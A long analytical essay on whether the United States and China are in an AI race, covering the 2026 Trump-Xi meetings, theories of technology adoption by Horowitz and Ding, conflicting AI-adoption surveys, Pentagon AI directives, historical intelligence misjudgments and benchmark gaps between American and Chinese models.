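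A harder objection is that China may want to race but lack the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. A government that wanted to race but could not get the chips would write plans much like China's, full of applications, efficiency and self-reliance. Supporters of export controls can therefore read the same plans as proof that the controls work, and nobody can settle the question from the plans alone. The best test would be to see what China did with a large supply of good chips, and the first result is ambiguous. When Trump allowed sales of the H200, Chinese buyers ordered few of them, partly because Beijing wanted its firms to use Chinese chips. Beijing put self-reliance ahead of quick access to compute, which a state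 would not do if it expected AGI to decide everything within a couple of years.

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing did not depend on China already racing in 2024. He expected the Party to "[wake] up to AGI" later and then move quickly, which a government that can direct banks, power companies and chip factories could probably do. If he is right, an American lead would offer protection in a race that has not yet begun, but pursuing that lead may also provoke the race. Rendall and colleagues share Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of China's present course, but warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold. They also note that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

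Analysts look for signs of a change in China's approach, such as the secrecy and technology controls that both superpowers imposed on nuclear research. China shows a few. In early 2025 the authorities advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States, apparently fearing that they would reveal secrets or be detained by Washington. If China's best laboratories stopped publishing their models and the state gathered the country's chips into a single project, that would be strong evidence for the American premise that China is running the same race. Neither had happened in public by late 2026.

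Many Chinese writers use the word "race". Asia Times (2026) reports that in July, after China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a discussion published by the think tank Brookings, a speaker named Edelman argued that people on both sides use the idea to serve their own ends. He thought Americans did so more, and that the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China". This counts against any claim that Americans invented the rivalry, but not against Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about superintelligence, since the Chinese commentators were celebrating partnerships, mainly with developing countries.

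Those partnerships are part of a contest that both governments are plainly in. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and that he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies including China, Russia and India. He wants to offer poorer countries an alternative to expensive Western systems, while the Trump administration wants the same countries to build on American chips and models. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* (2025) attributes China's lead in online shopping and mobile payments to a similar focus on practical uses.

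### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI moved higher on the agenda each time. Before that, the two governments had held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years. He and Xi Jinping discussed regulating AI and agreed to begin talks between their governments (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). Beijing confirmed the plan a few days later. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology (South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026)). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks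 between the two countries.

Xi came to Washington on 24 September. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that China agreed. At the White House, Xi instead said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, this was the first time the leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Neither offered to slow AI development. Trump had called the danger a "hoax", and Beijing saw little reason to slow down, partly because it was behind.

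In the same remarks, Xi said competition between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" that one side must lose (*'Let's race, not wrestle'* (2026)). He was talking about the whole relationship, not AI. He accepted the word "race" but described a contest in which the two sides spur each other on and neither is finally beaten, much like the open-ended competition between carmakers. This view suits China because Beijing thinks export controls are meant to hold it down, and the country that is behind has the most to gain from a rule against such tactics.

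At the September meeting the two governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel for serious incidents. Four days earlier in New York, Bessent had proposed an emergency hotline to Chinese officials. The White House called the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline is still useful without such rules, as the Cold War one was, but only if someone decides to use it. A laboratory that has lost control of a model, or discovered a dangerous ability in one, may not want to tell its own government, let alone a foreign one.

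The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that at their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again asked for closer coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control. Speaking at the Asia-Pacific summit there the same day, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". On his return he announced "joint guardrails" but still spoke of winning, telling reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

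Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November. He said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reported that none of the written statements from the meeting includes the agreement. It extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has said it wants to hand a major operation to a machine, so the new promise constrains them little. The uses of AI that their armies are actually developing, such as drones that pick out targets and software that recommends them, could go ahead unchanged. Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. Liao argues for clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, because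 commanders under pressure may otherwise come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Bessent insisted the promise had nothing to do with competition, which would continue (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington had tightened its rules on chips and rented compute three days before the meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks China needs to stop "this spiral" of controls and that Trump is Xi's best hope of stopping it (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). That gives Xi a reason to sound cooperative whatever his plans for AI are. His calls for human control are consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, but a country that was behind and wanted to slow the leader down would make them too.

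Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

### One word, two meanings

Of the two governments, only the American one changed its official term for AI in 2026. The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later and Xi's published remarks refer only to artificial intelligence.

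Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, including the chatbots and image generators that people already have, which also makes it harder to test the premise that China is running the same race. The claim that China is racing the United States for superintelligence is true if it means that Chinese companies want to sell good AI, but there is little evidence for it if it means that the Chinese state is trying to build a machine that outthinks humanity before America does. An official can now make the first claim and leave listeners believing the second.

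### Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen, after waiting while their lunch ran over. People who quote his 2017 remark about ruling the world usually leave out the rest. He went on to tell his audience of Russian schoolchildren that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its knowledge with everyone, as it did with nuclear technology. This suggests he expected Russia to be behind.

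Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, with goals for 2030, and gave a central role to Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. Sberbank and the technology company Yandex have built chatbots that work well in Russian, but Russia has no frontier model. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions cut off its legal supply of advanced chips. About 100,000 computer specialists, a tenth of the total, left that year and stayed away, according to Russia's digital minister.

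The war has also shown what Russia can do without frontier models. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found a small American-designed AI computer in a Russian drone that searches for targets and chooses them without an operator. Russia's drones need only cheap chips, many of which arrive through middlemen, and software that runs on them. Russia is therefore a serious competitor in using AI in battle, with years of practice, though it has almost no chance in a race to superintelligence. Trump told reporters in November that no country was close to the United States and China.

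## Who adopts new technology fastest

Russia's drones show that an army can use AI in battle without a frontier model of its own. A country can also invent something that others put to better use. Two American political scientists have built theories on this difference between inventing a technology and using it well. Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, asks which armed forces take up a new way of fighting. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University asks which economies spread a new technology most widely. Both lend some support to the claim that the fastest adopter wins, but neither thinks buying the technology early is enough.

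### Armies need money and the ability to change

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Together these make up the state's adoption capacity. The money needed depends mostly on the cost per unit, and is lower if civilians use the same technology.

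Horowitz uses the term *organisational capital* for a military's ability to change. A force has more of it if it defines its task broadly, as the US Marine Corps does compared with the Army, and if it spends more on experiments. Younger forces also have more, because habits become harder to change with age. He measures age by the time since the last regime change or defeat in a major war.

Expensive innovations favour rich states, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require deep reorganisation spread slowly, so the first state to master one keeps its advantage for longer. Horowitz's four main cases differ in both cost and the reorganisation they required, according to *Book Review*, an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, and Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in the journal Strategic Studies Quarterly.

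| Innovation | Cost | Reorganisation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies chose submarines and missiles to counter them, or relied on an ally |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The gap between major powers and other states widened |
| Dreadnought battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, because it had no large old fleet to replace |
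| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

The aircraft carrier is a clear case of an inventor losing its lead. The Royal Navy introduced it in 1918. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) writes that British admirals, who commanded the world's best battleships, saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, and in December 1941 Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor. Britain had the money and knowledge to build carriers, but the new ship threatened the status of the officers who would have had to promote it.

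Other explanations also fit. *Naval Air Operation*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites disarmament in the 1920s and 1930s. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 let the United States and Japan each turn two huge unfinished warships into carriers, while Britain already had several smaller, older ones. The Royal Air Force also controlled the navy's aircraft until the late 1930s. British officers understood carrier attack, as they showed when 21 of their biplanes crippled three Italian battleships at Taranto a year before Pearl Harbor, but they lacked large numbers of modern aircraft.

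American success with aircraft carriers came from learning during the Second World War as well as from early adoption. *War on the Waves*, in Military Strategy Magazine, describes American carrier aviation as fragile and doctrinally uncertain at first, until combat experience made it the centre of the country's sea power. The navy learned quickly enough to do better than its 1939 plans would have suggested.

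*Book Review* doubts that organisational capital has a precise meaning. Horowitz never quite defines it, so an analyst can easily conclude that a state had enough because it succeeded. The theory also largely leaves out how badly a state wants a weapon. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being very poor, while South Korea gave up its nuclear programme once the United States promised to protect it. The theory doesn't account for quantity either, so the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both count as having rifles. The review adds that Horowitz omits how well educated a country's workforce is, which is Ding's starting point.

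### Economies need many ordinary engineers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that power shifts to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its economy, wherever it was invented. Most scholars who study how technology moves power between states have focused instead on *leading sectors*, the newest and fastest-growing industries of each age. In their view, a state rises by dominating such an industry early and profiting while its near-monopoly lasts. Ding tests both views on three industrial revolutions.

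Britain led the first industrial revolution, from the late eighteenth century. Ding attributes its lead to the spread of machinery across many trades, whereas the usual explanation is its cotton mills and steam engines. That spread needed a large class of practical mechanics and engineers. France had excellent scientific schools, but Britain had *mechanics' institutes*, where working people could hear evening lectures, and associations that put engineers in touch with scientists and factory owners.

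During the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany dominated chemicals, the most advanced industry. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the most productive economy. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through their factories, and applied basic chemical processes in more industries than German firms did.

Computers drove the third industrial revolution. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread further and faster in the United States, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Japan's case is the most useful because the leading-sector view predicted a change of leader that did not happen.

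Ding argues that the common factor is education that widens the supply of people with the relevant engineering skills, first through evening lectures and later through university degrees in computer science. A few brilliant scientists can produce a breakthrough, but thousands of firms can use it only if each can hire someone who knows how to adapt it.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers accept much of his history but question its use. Daniel Drezner argues that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. If the benefits take decades to arrive, the next change of leading power may also be under way before any politician has a reason to act. Ding answers that economists can measure how general a technology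 is from the range of patents that mention it. He adds that scholars can at least tell governments what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would join the American pool of AI engineers.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding identifies which schools and institutions work only by looking at where diffusion succeeded. Horowitz's theory is circular in the same way. They also ask about political resistance, citing the Trump administration's efforts to block renewable energy.

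David Kang raises a simpler objection based on population size. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the American output per head to match the whole economy. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its output per head peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output at 71 per cent. The two figures cannot be based on the same prices, because half the population at 85 per cent of the output per head gives only about 43 per cent of the total. The 71 per cent evidently reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s, so Kang's argument is stronger.

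Ding asks how technology would have produced economic leadership *if* it was the driving force. He told the Brussels think tank ECIPE in a 2025 interview that he was not trying to explain everything that made Britain a great power. A state may therefore spread a technology better than any other and still fail to lead the world because it lacks people, territory or allies.

### What the theories predict for AI

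In his 2018 article, Horowitz left open whether militaries would adopt commercial AI so quickly that no country could keep a lead for long. Early adopters would gain much more if the most useful military systems came from secret defence research instead. He warned that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier but was surpassed by others in using it.

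Ding expected the United States to do well, judging it better placed than China to train people in the skills AI requires. He found that China trailed in software engineering, companies' use of digital tools and the ability to absorb information technology. He argued that American officials worry too much about stopping inventions from leaking to China and too little about spreading them at home.

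Engineering education may matter less for AI than it did for electricity. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and so could drive its own diffusion. If an AI agent can connect a company's software to a model, the company needs fewer engineers. Early evidence does not show AI replacing them. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), American employment of software developers rose 8.5 per cent in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, although AI agents were already doing much more of the work. Agents were involved in 83,000 completed changes to shared code on GitHub, a site for software projects, in May 2025 and in 2.3 million ten months later. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells coding agents, so it has an interest in reporting that they don't eliminate jobs.

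### The countries where most people use AI

The United States has most of the leading AI companies but is far from first in using their products. Microsoft estimates that 31.3 per cent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, which put the country 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first, at 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore at 63.4 per cent. Norway, Ireland and France were each just under 50 per cent. Worldwide the figure was 17.8 per cent, up from 16.3 per cent in the second half of 2025.

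Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* concluded that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption. It attributes the highest adoption rates to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. Broad adoption is easier in small rich states, where one ministry can reach most of the population and many people work in offices. Their lead brings them little power, because they have few users and depend on foreign models. Roughly six million people use AI in the Emirates, compared with nearly 70 million in the United States, and those in the Emirates mostly use American models.

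Among the top 25 countries, AI adoption rose fastest in South Korea, from 30.7 to 37.1 per cent in a single quarter. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to AI models' better performance in local languages. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered about half the questions correctly on a standard knowledge test in Japanese, and its successor GPT-4o reached about 80 per cent a year and a half later. Japan rose from 56th to 48th place in adoption between early 2025 and early 2026. An American firm's improvements to its model can therefore speed up adoption more in Japan than in the United States, which is hard to explain as a contest between national economies.

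These rankings measure whether people have used AI at all. In Ding's cases, productivity rose when firms reorganised around a technology, as factories did when each machine got its own motor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 70 per cent of surveyed organisations used generative AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. Adoption of agents, which carry out whole tasks rather than answer questions, was in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function. Measured by use, AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but most firms have yet to rebuild their work around it.

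### Why the surveys disagree

The Stanford report ranks the United States 24th, with 28.3 per cent of people using AI. These are Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, so the two rankings rest on the same data. The Stanford report's summary gives 54 per cent for the Emirates, but Etzioni quotes 64 per cent from the same report in *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise*. The higher number matches Microsoft's figure, which suggests that the 54 is an error.

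Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous activity on devices running its software rather than from surveys, and scales the result up using each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Americans use many Apple devices, so the estimate for the United States depends heavily on the device adjustment. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the count covers only selected websites and apps and leaves out AI built into other software, such as office programs. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and countries without enough data receive a regional average.

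Surveys give much higher numbers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of American adults under 65 said they had used generative AI by August 2025, nearly twice Microsoft's figure for that half-year. People may overstate their use or count AI summaries shown above their search results.

Surveys of companies disagree even more, largely because they count different companies. The Stanford report's figure of 88 per cent of organisations using AI comes from a business survey that managers of sizeable firms tend to answer. The US Census Bureau asks firms of every size, including restaurants and plumbers, whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its figure was about 10 per cent in autumn 2025, and rose to about 17 per cent when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services.

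| Measure | Whom it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, early 2026 | Americans aged 15 to 64, from device activity | 31% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, August 2025 | American adults under 65, by their own report | About 55% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Organisations in a business survey | 88% |
| Census Bureau, late 2025 | American firms of all sizes | About 17% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least ten workers | 20% |

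All of these can be roughly right. Suppose an economy has 90 firms of five workers and ten firms of 200. If nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI, 17 per cent of firms use it, but those firms employ 67 per cent of workers. The share of workers probably matters more for comparing national power, although a firm that "uses AI" may have given it to only a few of its staff.

Victor Seow, a Harvard historian of technology who reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. Much of the evidence on AI comes from companies that sell the technology and governments that have promised its adoption.

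### China's targets

China's AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 call for AI-enabled devices, agents and other applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. They also call for an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. For comparison, electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

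The State Council did not define the rate precisely. If a phone with an AI assistant counts as an intelligent device, China will get most of the way to the target as people replace their phones. If the target means that 90 per cent of firms run their operations with agents, it is very ambitious. Local officials have a strong incentive to use the first meaning when reporting progress, so the targets are better evidence of Beijing's goals than of what it will achieve.

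China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37 per cent of the population and twice as many as six months earlier. That share is higher than Microsoft's figure of 28.3 per cent for the United States but well below the 55 per cent from the American survey. Nobody has yet asked representative samples in both countries the same question at the same time, so it is not clear which country uses AI more.

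The signs are better for China in industry. Stanford HAI reports that organisations in China and Europe increased their use of AI fastest in 2025. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. A factory that already has robots and engineers to maintain them has done much of the reorganising that AI in manufacturing will need. Ding's doubts about China are mainly about software and services, where Chinese firms have been slower.

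### What Washington ordered its armed forces to do

The Department of War (2026) issued Hegseth's AI strategy on 9 January as a six-page memorandum. He called the transformation of warfare "a race" and told the armed forces to become "AI-first". On 5 June Trump extended the effort to the intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject. The two documents set many deadlines, of which these are the most important:

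| Order | Document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Make new AI models available to the forces | Hegseth's strategy | 30 days after each public release |
| Appoint an AI integration lead in each service and major command | Hegseth's strategy | 8 February 2026 |
| Write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services | Hegseth's strategy | 8 July 2026 |
| Update the directive on autonomy in weapons | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 |
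| Plan enough secure computing power for every agency | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 |
| Change buying rules to bring in models from several vendors | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 |

Hegseth made the 30-day rule a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also named seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader who reports monthly. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Officials must measure how fast they deploy each project, and a system's future funding will depend largely on how much people use it.

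A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not written into law. An office that refuses to share data must justify the refusal within seven days, and a military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Hegseth accepted in advance that some systems would be imperfectly aligned and might not do quite what their users intend.

These orders address Horowitz's second requirement, organisational change, more directly than most Pentagon technology plans have. Hegseth asked the services to imagine how they would have designed their procedures if today's AI had existed when they wrote them, which is the military equivalent of rearranging the factory. But his measures, which include the number of users and the days since a model's release, mostly reward easier changes. Putting a new chatbot on every desk costs little and requires hardly any reorganisation,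 so by Horowitz's reasoning rivals can match it quickly. Redesigning how a division plans an attack would be harder to copy, but these measures would not capture it.

The 30-day rule has applied since January, but the agencies had until October to propose common methods for testing AI, and the White House still had to review them. For nine months the forces had to field new models quickly without a shared standard for deciding whether they worked.

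### Contracts and control

"Any lawful use" means that a supplier may not forbid a military use that the law allows. Within weeks the clause led to an open conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on classified networks. The company refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Pentagon officials had a fair argument that elected leaders, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. But the dispute pushed a leading developer out of a programme designed to bring in the best models as fast as possible.

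Trump put the principle into NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Seven days after he signed it, the government itself caused an interruption when the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to turn off two models for every customer.

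The law firm Crowell & Moring advised contractors in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the coming directive on autonomous weapons might radically change the American approach to AI in war. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders responsible for what their systems do, but how much protection that gives depends on the rules agencies write under it.

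### What armies have actually adopted

The Pentagon's easiest success is GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025, a month before Hegseth's strategy, and within about two months more than a million of the department's three million people had tried it. Harder projects have moved more slowly. Project Maven, which began in 2017 to identify objects in drone video, had about 20,000 users by 2025. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it delivered hundreds. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in October 2026 may help, since new equipment does better when some officers' careers depend on it.

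Ukraine adopted faster than either great power because it had to. It created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and its factories and volunteers made more than a million drones that year. Russia copied much of this within months. It also led in some respects, such as small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed. Ukraine then copied those. This is what Horowitz predicts for a cheap innovation based on civilian parts: both sides adopt it, and each improvement gives a short advantage. Ukraine's speed helped it survive against a larger army but did not win the war.

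China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is harder to judge because it publishes few results. Georgetown's CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract award notices from the PLA from 2023 and 2024. The winners included many private companies and universities as well as state-owned arms makers, so the PLA is also buying commercial technology. Large uncrewed aircraft and submarines appeared in a Beijing parade in September 2025, but that doesn't establish whether units know how to use them.

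The PLA shows mixed signs of organisational capital. Xi is willing to reorganise it, and in 2024 he replaced the force responsible for space, cyber and information warfare, which he had created less than a decade earlier, with new ones. But the PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and Xi has removed many of its most senior generals, including his top uniformed deputy, Zhang Youxia, whom the authorities placed under investigation in January 2026. Officers who fear the next purge have little reason to propose risky experiments. American officers can learn from two decades of recent combat, though it was mostly against insurgents who had no air force.

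By Horowitz's measure of organisational age, the American forces are younger than China's if the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan counts as a defeat in a major war. Otherwise, both are old. Analysts would do better to watch which army lets junior officers change its procedures, although outsiders can seldom see that in China.

### Which technologies reward speed

Early adoption has helped states least with hypersonic weapons. These weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, because a missile unit can replace one missile with another. Russia and China gained only modest advantages from their head start. A state that waits can watch its rivals' tests and buy a better missile later, as long as it keeps enough other weapons to deter an attack in the meantime.

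Early investment helps in some parts of biotechnology. A company that builds fermentation plants before its competitors gains experience they cannot buy, and Chinese contract manufacturers have benefited from this. With finished drugs, being first mainly benefits patients. Regulators and doctors set the pace of adoption, and a country that approves a good drug two years late can still buy it.

Chipmakers improve with every wafer they process, so a late start in chip manufacturing is a serious disadvantage, as SMIC has found. A country that starts late can still put the latest chips into its phones and cars at once if it can buy them, and American export controls matter because they take that option away.

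Adopting AI quickly matters most where opponents or competitors act on the same timescale. A government that uses AI to find flaws in its own software needs to find them before an attacker with a similar model does, and a delay of a few weeks can be damaging. Drone units in Ukraine face similar pressure. In hospitals, schools and most offices, a late adopter loses some experience but avoids early mistakes and gets a better and cheaper product. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

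## Who is ahead, and how long a lead lasts

Falling prices help countries that adopt AI late. Whether a country that develops its own AI late can also catch up depends partly on how far behind it is, which is hard to judge. American officials have twice badly misjudged a rival's position, and both mistakes changed what the United States built.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. A month later a panel of outside experts under Rowan Gaither advised President Eisenhower to raise the planned number of American long-range missiles from 80 to 600. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which stood to get the new American missiles, gave higher estimates. John F. Kennedy, then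 a senator, popularised the phrase "missile gap" and campaigned on it for the presidency.

American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The Soviet Union had deployed only four R-7A missiles, which were huge and took hours to prepare for launch. The United States already had dozens of long-range missiles, so the missile gap was in its favour.

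The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make and assumed the factories were making that many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. Correcting the estimate did little to slow the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union, which was behind by then, built up its own forces in response and had more land-based missiles than the United States by about 1970.

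### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse, using many processors at once and programs written as rules of logic. In a 1983 book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might take over the computer industry. The warning sounded plausible because Japanese firms were then overtaking American ones in memory chips.

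The Defense Department launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, hoping to develop machine intelligence and, along the way, a self-driving vehicle. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law so that competitors could do research together. Britain set up its own programme, named after John Alvey, who led the committee that proposed it.

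Japan had spent a little over 50 billion yen, about $400 million, when the project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built working parallel machines and improved the languages for programming them, but the machines failed commercially because ordinary processors had become so fast that computers specialised for logic offered little advantage. The American programme did not produce machine intelligence either, but it paid for early work on parallel computers and self-driving vehicles that later engineers used.

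The Americans had the facts wrong about the Soviet missiles but mostly right about the Japanese computers. The Japanese project was real and its aims were public, but the Americans treated the plan as if it had already succeeded.

A rival can also be closer than it appears. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

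### The gap between the best models

AI models are easier to assess than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can give a released model a set of tasks, called a *benchmark*, and mark the answers. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

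The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with its own set of benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI works for a government that has declared itself in a race, and the Action Plan directs it to assess Chinese models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, concluded in its 2026 edition that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). The comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 led with more than 1,300 Arena points, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched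 the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent.

The percentage gap between Arena scores is misleading because the scale has no natural zero. If the leader has 1,500 points and a rival has 1,460, the gap is about 2.7 per cent, and under the usual formula for such ratings the leader would win 56 per cent of the votes between them. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing the voting pattern. Votes also depend on taste. If two models both write a pleasant email, voters will split almost evenly between the emails, even if only one of the models can repair a large program.

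Tests with correct answers can also give very different gaps. In October 2026 Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared the leaders on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

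American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models did worse. LiveBench may also have become too easy to show differences between the best models, since several score above 80 out of 100.

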